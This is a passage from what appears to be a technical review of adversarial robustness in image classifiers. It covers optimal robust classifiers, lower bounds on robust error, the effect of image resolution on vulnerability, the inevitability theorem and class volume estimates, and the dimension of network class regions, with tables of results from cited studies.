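| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The networks classified 98% to 100% of unaltered pictures correctly, about as well as the optimal classifier, but changes that people can hardly see fooled them on faces. The gap in robustness between the networks and the optimal classifier was much narrower on digits. Using wider or deeper networks did not help, nor did training on up to a million pictures, so a shortage of samples does not explain the networks' vulnerability here. TRADES, a leading method of training on attacked pictures, made the networks robust at only one of its settings, and that setting made them considerably less accurate on unaltered pictures.

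The kernel machine learned a fairly robust rule from the same data, but on ten of the twelve face tasks it classified only 86% to 96% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 100% for the optimal classifier.

Accuracy under attack is not very informative in this experiment, because an attacker without a size limit can fool any classifier. The optimal classifier's accuracy was 0% on all fifteen tasks, but the kernel machine still classified 22% of the eyeglasses pictures correctly. The search must have missed changes that would fool the kernel machine, since the attacker could always swap in a picture of the other class. The search may also have overestimated the lengths of the changes needed to fool it elsewhere.

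Any boundary between $v=0.05$ and $v=1.95$ separates the strips almost perfectly, so training for accuracy does not favor the middle. This may explain why ordinary training misses the optimum. Similarly, in a two-dimensional set from *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), both labels are equally likely inside a central square, so every boundary there is equally accurate. The best possible accuracy on this set is 80%. Of the methods compared, ordinary training had the highest accuracy on unaltered points but was the most vulnerable to every attack tried.

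### Are the synthetic sets too easy?

These pictures are not photographs, but they are fairly close. Networks trained on the symmetric sets and tested on real CelebA photographs were on average five points less accurate than networks trained on the real ones. A more serious difference is that the synthetic classes are easier to separate. Networks are right on practically every synthetic smile but on only about 89% of real ones. The fitted models have apparently lost the ambiguous faces, which are the ones nearest to the other class. Richardson and Weiss also imposed the equal noise, and they accept that real data may be asymmetric.

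They repeated the comparison on real photographs, for which the optimal classifier is unknown. On five CelebA tasks and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the networks were again fragile, and fooling the kernel machines took much larger changes. On the CIFAR-10 pairs the kernel machines were on average seven points less accurate than the networks, so a trade-off between accuracy and robustness would explain those results as well as a failure of training would. The results on the synthetic sets show that standard training can miss a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but not how often such a classifier exists for photographs.

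### The lowest possible error on real pictures

Another approach treats a finite set of real images as the whole distribution, so the coupling theorem gives the lowest possible robust error exactly. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and computed the distance between every pair of images from different classes. Two such images conflict if they are within $2r$ of each other. A standard matching algorithm then finds the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no image, and any classifier makes at least one error on each of these pairs.

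Adversarial training stopped working at an l2 budget of 3.8 for the digits 3 and 7, 4.8 for classes 3 and 7 of Fashion-MNIST, and 1.5 for classes 3 and 7 of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classes are farther apart than the digits according to the calculation, yet training failed on them at a much smaller budget. For l-infinity changes, the lowest possible error was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5, at which every pixel can be changed to mid-grey.

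With more than two classes, conflicts can involve three pictures at once. Suppose three equally common pictures belong to different classes. If an attacker can make any two of them look the same, but not all three, a classifier that chooses at random between the two candidates is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three look the same, a classifier that chooses at random among them is right a third of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, found that such triples make almost no difference until the lowest possible error is above 40%. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) found much the same for errors below 30%, with 100 pictures per class. Leaving out triples saves computing time. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, counting pairs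 took three minutes and including triples took almost three hours.

On the full ten-class training sets, Dai and colleagues compared the lowest possible error with the best certified networks of the time, which come with a proof that no change within the budget can alter a certain share of their answers:

| Pictures | l2 budget | Lowest possible error on the training set | Error of the best certified network |
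|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | about 0 | 27% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | about 0 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | about 0 | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | about 0 | 80% |

The l-infinity changes of 8/255 that fool standard CIFAR-10 networks have an l2 length of at most 1.7, which is within the range where the calculation gives an error of 0. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 picture to the nearest picture of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class, so a typical picture has no conflict until the budget passes 4. For MNIST, the distances are 4.3 to 7.1. Conflicts are also concentrated in a few pairs of classes. At a budget of 3, the digit pairs 4/9 and 7/9 conflict far more than other pairs. In CIFAR-10, birds and deer conflict the most.

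*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the calculation to cross-entropy, the measure of error that most networks minimize in training.

### What a finite collection hides

An error of 0 in such a calculation is weak evidence that a robust classifier exists. In the two-pattern model with 10,000 informative bits that are each right 51% of the time, 100 flips defeat every classifier. Suppose the matching method is applied to 2,000 samples from each class. Two samples from different classes differ in about 5,002 bits, with a standard deviation of 50, and even the closest of the four million pairs differ in about 4,750. The method therefore gives a lowest possible error of 0 for every budget up to roughly 2,370 flips, more than twenty times the true critical budget.

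A finite collection is sparse, so a classifier can be tailored to it. As García Trillos and García Trillos note, the calculation does not penalize what a classifier does beyond the attack distance from the given pictures. On average, the result for a sample can therefore only understate the true optimum, and the estimate rises as pictures are added. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a budget of 2, Dai and colleagues found 0.20% with 1,000 pictures per class and 0.45% with the full training set. At 3.5 the figures were 22.8% and 25.9%, which are high enough to show that the digits are hard to defend at that budget. A figure of 0 for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2 leaves the true optimum unknown.

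The calculations do show that TRADES can fail to fit the training pictures robustly. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures each of planes, birds and ships, it could not get the robust error much below 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error was near 0. Guessing would give 67%. Training and the calculation used the same pictures, so a lack of data can't be the cause. Larger networks helped only at a budget of 1. Leaving out the pictures that even the optimal classifier gets wrong increased the error, from 57% to 64% at a budget of 3. A classifier that fits the training pictures robustly must exist, but it might do badly on new ones.

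### Splitting the robust error in two

An inequality from November 2026 helps to locate a classifier's failure. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure errors by how far they exceed the Bayes error. Let $e_0$ be a classifier's excess ordinary error, $e_r$ its excess robust error at budget $r$, and $b_r$ the probability that an input lies within $r$ of a point where the classifier gives a different answer. For every classifier and every distribution,

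$$\tfrac12\,(e_0+b_r)\;\le\; e_r\;\le\; e_0+b_r .$$

The proof treats each input separately. If the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the attacker's reach of the input, the attack doesn't change the excess error. If it gives both answers, the attacker can always choose the wrong one. In that case the excess robust error is $1-m$, where $m$ is the probability of the input's less likely label. The ordinary excess is 0 or $1-2m$, and the input adds 1 to $b_r$, so the sum on the right is 1 or $2-2m$. Either way, $1-m$ is at least half the sum and at most the whole sum.

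Zhang and colleagues state the result for l2 changes, but the argument also works for bit flips. For 10,000 bits that are each right 51% of the time, the majority vote's ordinary error equals the Bayes error of 2.3%, so its ordinary excess error is 0. With a budget of 50 flips, its robust error is 15.9%, which is 13.6 percentage points above the Bayes error. Flipping at most 50 bits changes the answer on 15.7% of samples.

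On the symmetric face sets, the Bayes error is close to 0 and the networks' ordinary error is at most 2%, so almost all of the networks' robust error must come from $b_r$. This means their boundaries pass close to typical pictures, which a test on unaltered pictures cannot detect.

The inequality also explains the lopsided strips. With a budget of 0.1, the Bayes-optimal classifier has no excess ordinary error, but half of all pictures are near its boundary. Widening the band adds about half a percentage point to the ordinary error and reduces the share near the boundary to about 1%. Zhang and colleagues base a lower limit on the same trade-off. Where the more likely label switches back and forth over short distances, a classifier can ignore a switch and make more ordinary errors, or follow it and leave inputs near a boundary. In the worst case, the attack therefore does some harm even to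 a learner who knows the distribution. Unlike the inequality, that result assumes that inputs fill the whole space with a density bounded away from zero, whereas photographs occupy only a tiny part of it.

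## The same images at rising resolution

Researchers can resize a photograph to vary the number of pixels while keeping its content the same. If larger versions are easier to attack, the added pixels must be part of the reason. The two-pattern model shows which kinds of added pixels could have that effect.

### Three ways to add pixels

Take a black-and-white picture of 50 by 50 pixels. All 2,500 pixels are informative, and each agrees with its class pattern 52% of the time. The Bayes error is 2.3%. The critical budget, at which even the optimal robust classifier does no better than guessing, is 50 flips, or 2% of the pixels. Now enlarge the picture to 200 by 200, or 40,000 pixels. The new pixels may bring independent evidence as good as the old, they may copy the old ones, or the same total evidence may be spread more thinly over all of them:

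| Picture | Each pixel is right | Bayes error | Critical budget | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 | 52% | 2.3% | 50 flips | 2% |
| 200 by 200, independent evidence | 52% | $6\times10^{-16}$ | 800 flips | 2% |
| 200 by 200, copied pixels | 52% | 2.3% | 800 flips | 2% |
| 200 by 200, evidence spread thinner | 50.5% | 2.3% | 200 flips | 0.5% |

Copying turns each pixel into a block of 16 identical ones, so the true pattern's lead becomes 16 times larger, while each flip still reduces it by only two votes. The classifier has to count every pixel to get the full benefit. If it first rounded each block to its majority colour, nine flips would reverse a block, and about 450 flips would defeat it instead of 800.

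For 0/1 pixels, the mean squared error of an attack is the share of pixels flipped, and the total squared change is the number of flips. Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of pixels by about 39. If the new pixels are copies or provide equally good independent evidence, the best classifier tolerates the same mean squared error. If the same total evidence is spread over more pixels, the tolerated error falls by a factor of $\sqrt{39}$, about 6.

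For real-valued pixels with normal noise and an l2 limit, copies and independent evidence again leave the tolerated mean squared error unchanged, but thinner evidence reduces it more. The distance from a typical input to the best boundary depends only on the total evidence. When that total is fixed, so is the total squared change needed to reach the boundary, and averaging it over 39 times as many pixels divides the mean squared error by 39.

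### Food, seeds and fake pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on three sets of pictures: VegSeed (4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes) and ResynthDB (17,411 AI-generated pictures, classified by which of ten generators made them). They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 colour values per picture.

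At each size they trained three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder that they left unchanged. Each network came in four versions: one with standard training, one trained on attacked pictures, and two that first cleaned their input, either by JPEG compression or with a denoising network. In total they trained 192 networks, each for a single size.

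The attack followed the gradient and looked for the smallest l2 change that altered a correct answer. The table gives the mean squared error, in millionths, that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly:

| Pictures and network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50, standard training | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 8-fold |
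| Food-30, ResNet-50, trained on attacked pictures | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| Food-30, MobileNet, standard training | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.945 | 0.449 | 28-fold |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, standard training | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 130-fold |

On Food-30, all 16 kinds of network became easier to fool with every increase in image size. On ResynthDB, all 16 were easier to fool at 400 pixels than at 64, though two did not get worse at every step. From 64 to 400 pixels, the robustness of the most robust network at each size fell 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB.

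Multiplying by the number of values gives the total squared change:

| Pictures and network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50, standard training | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, trained on attacked pictures | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Food-30, MobileNet, standard training | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, standard training | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.016 | 0.025 |

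If the new pixels brought equally good independent evidence or copied the old ones, the total would rise 39-fold, and no row matches this. The two ResNet-50 rows for Food-30 are close to the prediction for bits with thinner evidence, where the total rises about 6-fold. The MobileNet row is closer to the prediction for normal noise, where the total stays the same.

In the ResynthDB row, which fits none of the three, the total change needed is smaller for the largest pictures than for the smallest. Extra pixels cannot make an optimal robust classifier easier to attack, because it could always ignore them. At 400 pixels a side, the attack on this network is about as large as changing 1,600 of the 480,000 values by one step on the 256-step scale. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect of size may be stronger where classification relies on weaker cues. Traces that an image generator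 leaves in fine detail would be such cues, and shrinking the pictures would destroy many of them.

Attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label also became easier as image size increased, but they required a larger mean squared error than attacks that could produce any wrong label. For the most robust Food-30 networks, the error was 3.6 times as large at 64 pixels and 2.6 times as large at 400. On ResynthDB, this ratio had no clear trend.

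### What else changed with the size

Some of the fall in robustness of the networks trained on attacked pictures may come from weaker training attacks at the larger sizes. The training attack took at most 200 steps of 0.01. If these are l2 lengths, as is usual for this attack, it could move a picture by at most 2 in total, whatever its size. That allows a mean squared error of up to 326 millionths at 64 pixels but only 8 millionths at 400.

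CLIP accepts only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so every picture was resized first and the encoder always received 150,528 values. The mean squared error needed to fool the standard CLIP network on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold between the smallest and the largest pictures. Since the number of values entering the encoder was constant, it cannot explain this drop. Possible explanations are the amount of detail in the pictures and, if the attack acts on the picture before resizing, the attacker's freedom.

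*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives an example of the effect of this freedom. Its networks detected pictures from outside a known set of classes, and they enlarged CIFAR pictures from 32 to 384 pixels a side before processing them. Attacks on the enlarged pictures, which had many more pixels to alter, were more effective than attacks on the small originals.

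The convolutional networks had all been pre-trained on ImageNet, usually on images of around 224 pixels a side or more. Fine-tuning at 64 pixels had to adapt them to quite different images, which may increase or decrease their robustness.

The study also used only one type of attack. A better attack might reduce the change needed to fool the networks by different amounts at different image sizes. This matters most for the networks that clean their input, since gradients may not be very useful for finding attacks through JPEG compression. Still, the choice of attack alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall across so many networks.

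### A theorem that makes attacks inevitable

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from theory that attributes adversarial vulnerability to high dimension itself. Its best-known result for images is in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which treats an image as a point in the unit cube, with one axis from 0 to 1 for each pixel value. The paper assumes that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number $U$, which is 1 for a class spread evenly over the cube and larger for every other class.

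Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume to this class. Then with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

a random input of the class is either misclassified already or can be pushed into another class by a change of l2 length at most $\epsilon$. (The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct to $\pi$.)

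The proof resembles the one for errors on binary strings, with a flat boundary in place of a Hamming ball:

1. Replacing each of $n$ independent normal variables $z$ by $\Phi(z)$ gives a uniformly random point in the cube. Since $\Phi$ never has a slope above $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.4$, a move of length $2.5\epsilon$ among the normal variables becomes a move of at most $\epsilon$ in the cube.
2. Among all sets with a given probability under the normal distribution, a half-space gains the least when it is expanded. The inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube, so everything within $\epsilon$ of them fills at least $\Phi(2.5\epsilon)$.
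3. Only the remaining volume is safe from attack, and the class has at most $U$ times that volume as its probability of being there.

With $U=1$ and $\epsilon=2$, all but about 3 in 10 million inputs are misclassified or open to attack. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length $\epsilon=2$ changes a typical pixel value by 1.3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A similar bound, $1-2U\exp(-r^2/n)$, holds for an opponent who may replace $r$ coordinates. The method gives little for l-infinity changes, because $\epsilon$ must then be below 1.

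A class with $U=1$ is pure static, however, and the strength of the theorem depends on how fast $U$ grows with the number of pixels. If every value in a class stays within one half of its range, $U$ is at least $2^n$, and for large $n$ the theorem gives a useful bound only if the mean squared error exceeds $\ln 2/\pi=0.22$. This means moving a typical value by 0.47, nearly half the range from black to white. Shafahi and colleagues point out that neighbouring pixels in real pictures are strongly correlated, which makes $U$ very large, and that the theory allows such classes to be relatively safe.

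### Classes confined to a tiny volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give a necessary condition for robust classification when inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge. They prove that if a classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta$ against l2 changes of length $\epsilon$, then at least one class has at least $1-\delta$ of its probability inside a set of volume at most $Ce^{-\epsilon n}$, where $C$ is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

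The inputs that withstand every attack lie in the region with their label, at least $\epsilon$ from its edge. Removing a layer of thickness $\epsilon$ from any region of the ball leaves at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of that region's volume. With 3,072 values per image and $\epsilon=0.01$, at most $4\times10^{-14}$ of the volume remains.

The proof of Shafahi and colleagues gives a similar condition for the cube. If an attack has mean squared error $\gamma$, the safe inputs of a class fill at most about $e^{-\pi\gamma n}$ of the cube, so a robust classifier needs the class to be almost entirely inside a set that small. A convenient measure of how tightly a class is confined is

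$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{n},$$

and the condition is that $\lambda$ be at least $\pi\gamma$. For changes of 8/255 to every value, this requires a $\lambda$ of only 0.003.

A small volume does not guarantee robustness, since two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that contains nearly all its probability, and very little of its probability may lie within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' sets. A robust classifier then exists. It predicts a class at every point within $\epsilon$ of that class's set, except at points that are also within $\epsilon$ of another class's set.

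Pal and colleagues give an example on the surface of a sphere, a setting covered by a theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. One class is concentrated around a single point so tightly that its density has no upper limit, and the other is spread evenly over the sphere outside a small cap. The theorem then gives no useful bound, and a flat cut separates the classes robustly. Pal and colleagues note that even if such a classifier exists, an algorithm may not be able to find it.

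### Measuring the volume of a class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for their three sets. For each class they found the principal components, which are the directions along which its pictures vary, ordered from most variation to least. They then drew the smallest box with edges along these directions that contained every picture of the class, and computed its volume:

| Pictures | Box around | 32 pixels a side | 48 | 64 | 96 |
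|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | One class (average) | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed | The whole set | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | One class (average) | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30 | The whole set | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | One class (average) | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB | The whole set | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

The edges of a box have a typical length of $e^{-\lambda}$, on a scale where the cube has edges of 1. For a VegSeed class, this length shrinks from 0.45 at 32 pixels a side to 0.05 at 96. The classes meet the volume condition for changes of 8/255 more than 200 times over, and the margin grows with resolution.

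The inevitability theorem's bound is informative only when $\pi\gamma$ exceeds $\lambda$. For VegSeed, that means moving a typical value by half its range at 32 pixels and by 96% of its range at 96 pixels. Actual attacks on the networks, at 64 pixels and above, succeeded with changes of a few hundredths of the range or far less, which are too small for the bound to be informative. The attacks also get easier as resolution rises, even though the bound then needs larger changes to be informative.

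The estimates of $\lambda$ also have weaknesses. A box has no volume if there are fewer pictures than values per picture, because the pictures then don't vary in some direction. Each class had between 300 and a few thousand pictures, but a picture of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 versions of the pictures in each class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and JPEG compression, such as 100 versions of each of 300 photographs for VegSeed. They describe this as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class.

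Even with 30,000 independent samples the boxes would be too small, because the principal components adapt to chance patterns in the sample and pick out directions in which it happens to vary little. In a calculation for pure noise, this error raises $\lambda$ by about 0.03 at 32 pixels a side and by about 0.4 at 96, where there are barely more samples than values. The observed rise was between 1.4 and 2.1, so an error of this size does not account for it. The true error is probably larger, though, because a hundred versions of the same photograph are far from independent. There is also an opposite error, because a box fits a curved set of pictures loosely, which makes $\lambda$ too low.

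A rising $\lambda$ does not show that the classes become easier to defend, because one would expect $\lambda$ to rise anyway as neighbouring pixels become more alike. For example, enlarging a picture by copying its pixels confines it to a flat slice of the cube. The slice has no volume, so $\lambda$ becomes infinite, but the best achievable robustness per pixel does not change. The table also shows that the whole set is nearly as confined as a single class, so most of the confinement is shared by all these pictures and does little to tell the classes apart. The condition that would guarantee a robust classifier concerns the distance between classes, which the study did not measure because it describes this as intractable for real pictures.

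### Shrinking the picture first

To find out whether larger pictures must be more vulnerable, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels a side to 56 and 112 by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. After ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were much easier to fool, but Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible robustness does not get worse. If every classifier for the small digits is vulnerable with some probability to l2 changes of length $\epsilon$, then every classifier for digits $b$ times as wide is vulnerable with the same probability to changes of length $b\epsilon$, and vice versa. Changes of these two lengths have the same mean squared error per pixel.

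Half of the proof uses a classifier that averages each block of the large picture and passes the result to a classifier for small pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a change, so the combined classifier tolerates changes at least as large, by this measure, as the small one does. This step works for any pictures whose block averages look like the small versions, not only for those made by copying pixels. The pictures in the 2026 study should very nearly meet this condition, although that study shrank them by a slightly different method.

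On Food-30, the attack needed a mean squared error of 316 millionths to fool the most robust 64-pixel network on 90% of pictures. A classifier that averaged 256-pixel pictures down to 64 and used this network should tolerate about the same error, compared with 86.5 millionths for the most robust network trained at 256. It would lose whatever accuracy the finer detail provides. The loss of robustness at higher resolution therefore comes from using the finer detail and from how people train the networks, and is not inevitable for every classifier.

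Training on attacked pictures had this effect in the MNIST test. The l2 change the networks withstood doubled each time the width doubled, so the tolerated mean squared error stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the best possible. The doubling is weak evidence for this, since even a poor network would show it if it in effect shrank the picture first.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain why ordinary training does worse in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Before training, a unit with $n$ inputs usually gets random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt n$, which keeps its output at a steady scale. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the output by about $n\times\epsilon/\sqrt n=\epsilon\sqrt n$, so the same $\epsilon$ does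 more damage in a larger picture. They prove this for a wide range of untrained networks, whatever their layout. The tolerated mean squared error falls like $1/n$, or 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels a side, which is not far from the 28-fold fall of the MobileNet on Food-30.

They then tested trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged by copying pixels, from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. Accuracy was the same at every size, but vulnerability grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Training on attacked pictures slowed this growth. When that training was strong enough, it nearly removed the growth, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

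A related theory concerns directions in which the training pictures hardly vary. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimate that CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, vary locally in only about 9 to 32 directions, depending on the method. They analyse a two-layer network trained to convergence on clusters of data that vary in few directions, where each cluster also has a small random offset in the unused directions. The trained weights are weighted sums of the training samples, so they pick up these offsets. The offsets act like constants on ordinary inputs and do no harm there, but an attacker can move along them. As the number of unused directions grows, the l2 change needed to fool the network shrinks, and the l-infinity change needed tends to zero. The proof requires the cluster centres to be nearly at right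 angles to each other, which is a strong assumption for photographs. However, the theory predicts the result of the copying experiments, that extra resolution without extra detail leaves accuracy unchanged and makes the network easier to fool.

Real detail can help a network that is trained for robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, which were 256 pixels a side and fell into 12 broad classes. After adversarial training, networks given the full-size photographs combined accuracy and robustness much better than networks given the shrunken ones.

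Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found something similar without retraining. They trained eight networks on attacked pictures of 224 pixels a side, with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and tested them at other sizes with AutoAttack. All eight were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, where their accuracy on attacked pictures was 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points higher than at 224. The largest network classified 56.1% of attacked pictures correctly at 224 and 57.3% at 256. Against changes of up to 8/255, it classified 30.4% correctly at 224, 31.0% at 256 and 27.9% at 320.

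For l2 changes, they found marginal gains when they held the budget per pixel constant. The two-pattern model predicts this result for copied pixels and a worse one for thinner evidence. But an image 288 pixels on a side has only 1.65 times as many pixels as one 224 on a side, so thinner evidence would have lowered the tolerated mean squared error by only a fifth to two fifths.

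## How much of image space a network assigns to each class

A ten-class network gives one of its ten labels to every possible image, including images that show nothing recognizable. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random pixel values, altered them at random and kept the versions that raised a network's confidence in a chosen class. Within 200 generations, an MNIST network was typically 99.99% confident that images resembling static were digits. The same search mostly failed on ImageNet, but following the gradient of the network's confidence produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that in a high-dimensional space, a network may give a class a much larger region than its training images occupy.

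*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains part of this. If we keep multiplying an input by larger numbers, it eventually enters a region where a ReLU network is linear and stays there. One class's score then grows without limit relative to the others, so the confidence tends to 100%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures because pixel values are bounded, but an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had an average confidence of 82.5% on blurred noise, compared with 94.9% on real test pictures.

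In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues measured these regions and proposed that their size causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" region fills most of image space, a photograph of a dog can't be far from it. Under this explanation, the problem is in the network, whereas the inevitability theorem of Shafahi and colleagues depends on how widely the images are spread.

### Sampling a region and counting its dimensions

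Salvatore and colleagues define a class's region as all inputs for which the network's probability for that class exceeds a threshold, which is 80% in their ImageNet tests. To draw a sample, they start with an image whose pixel values are random between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient in small steps to raise the class's probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes the threshold. They draw up to a million samples per region and estimate its dimension in two ways.

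The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_i$ of the samples along their principal components:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

For three pixel values with variances 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 3. With variances 4, 1 and 1 it is $36/18=2$, and with 1, 1 and 0.01 it is 2.02, because a direction with almost no variation adds little. The ratio depends only on the relative sizes of the variances, so it stays the same if every variance shrinks a millionfold.

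The other measure, two nearest neighbours (2NN), estimates dimension by comparing the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension $d$, the second distance is more than twice the first with probability $2^{-d}$, which is 1/2 for points on a line and 1/1,024 in ten dimensions. 2NN gives too low an estimate when the true dimension is high. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested it on random points in balls of known dimension and found that the shortfall grows with the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat their 2NN figures for networks as lower bounds.

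### Regions that fill nearly every dimension

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was above 130,000 out of 150,528. Real photographs of a single class had a participation ratio of about 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and a 2NN dimension of about 24 on CIFAR-10.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, so any phrase can define a class. Regions for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" had about 135,000 dimensions, and images sampled from them looked like static. As a control, they used a string of random letters, and the search again found static that CLIP confidently matched with the text. Small coordinated changes to an image can evidently raise CLIP's score for any text, so the size of the "bedroom" region has little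 to do with what bedrooms look like.

The figures for the standard networks are almost exactly those of pure static. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a finite sample makes the participation ratio too small. With $N$ samples and every coordinate observed,

$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}}\approx\frac1N+\frac1{\text{true}}.$$

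For a million samples of independent random values, this formula gives about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 131,000 at ImageNet size. So the search hardly changed the random noise it started from.

### The ellipsoid model

To explain why a high-dimensional region should be close to everything, Salvatore and colleagues model it as a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a cube with $n$. The centre is a random point of the cube, and so is the picture under attack. In each coordinate, the difference between two independent random points has variance $\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac16$. The ellipsoid has no extent in $n-d$ directions, so the attacker must cover the whole difference there, which contributes $(n-d)/6$ to the squared distance. In the other $d$ directions the picture is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the attacker only has to reach the surface. Treating the ellipsoid as a ball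 whose radius $R$ is the root mean square of its semi-axes gives

$$\text{expected squared distance}\approx\frac{n-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right)^2.$$

At CIFAR-10 size, this falls almost in a straight line from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rises from 0 to 3,072.

That fall depends on $R$ as much as on $d$. With $R=16$, the typical distance of a random picture from the centre of the cube, the formula gives a squared distance of 512 at $d=0$, 256 at $d=1{,}536$ and 44 at $d=3{,}072$. With $R=0.5$, the squared distance is still 490 at $d=3{,}072$. A region must therefore be wide as well as high-dimensional to be close to all of image space, and the participation ratio does not measure width.

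The model also assumes that the region is convex and placed at random, independently of the picture, and it allows the ellipsoid to extend outside the cube. These assumptions may not hold for a network. Even at full dimension, a squared distance of 44 is an l2 distance of 6.6, about four times the largest l2 change that an l-infinity limit of 8/255 allows. So although the model predicts that distance falls as dimension rises, it does not predict that attacks as small as the real ones succeed.

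### Eighteen networks of different robustness

If large regions cause vulnerability, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues took 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, almost all trained for robustness against changes of up to 8/255, and found a clear negative correlation between dimension and accuracy under attack. These are some of the individual class regions:

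| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio of the region | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 (average) | Static |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Static |
| 60.04% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Recognizable for these classes |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Recognizable for these classes |

The distance from static to a class region followed the same pattern. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as dimension rose. The ellipsoid model allows at most 512, but the measured distances are upper limits because gradient ascent may not find the nearest point. Static might be a poor substitute for photographs, so Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes and moved them into the "truck" region. These distances were slightly shorter than those from static, and the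 two were strongly correlated across networks. On ImageNet, dimension again fell and distance rose as robustness increased.

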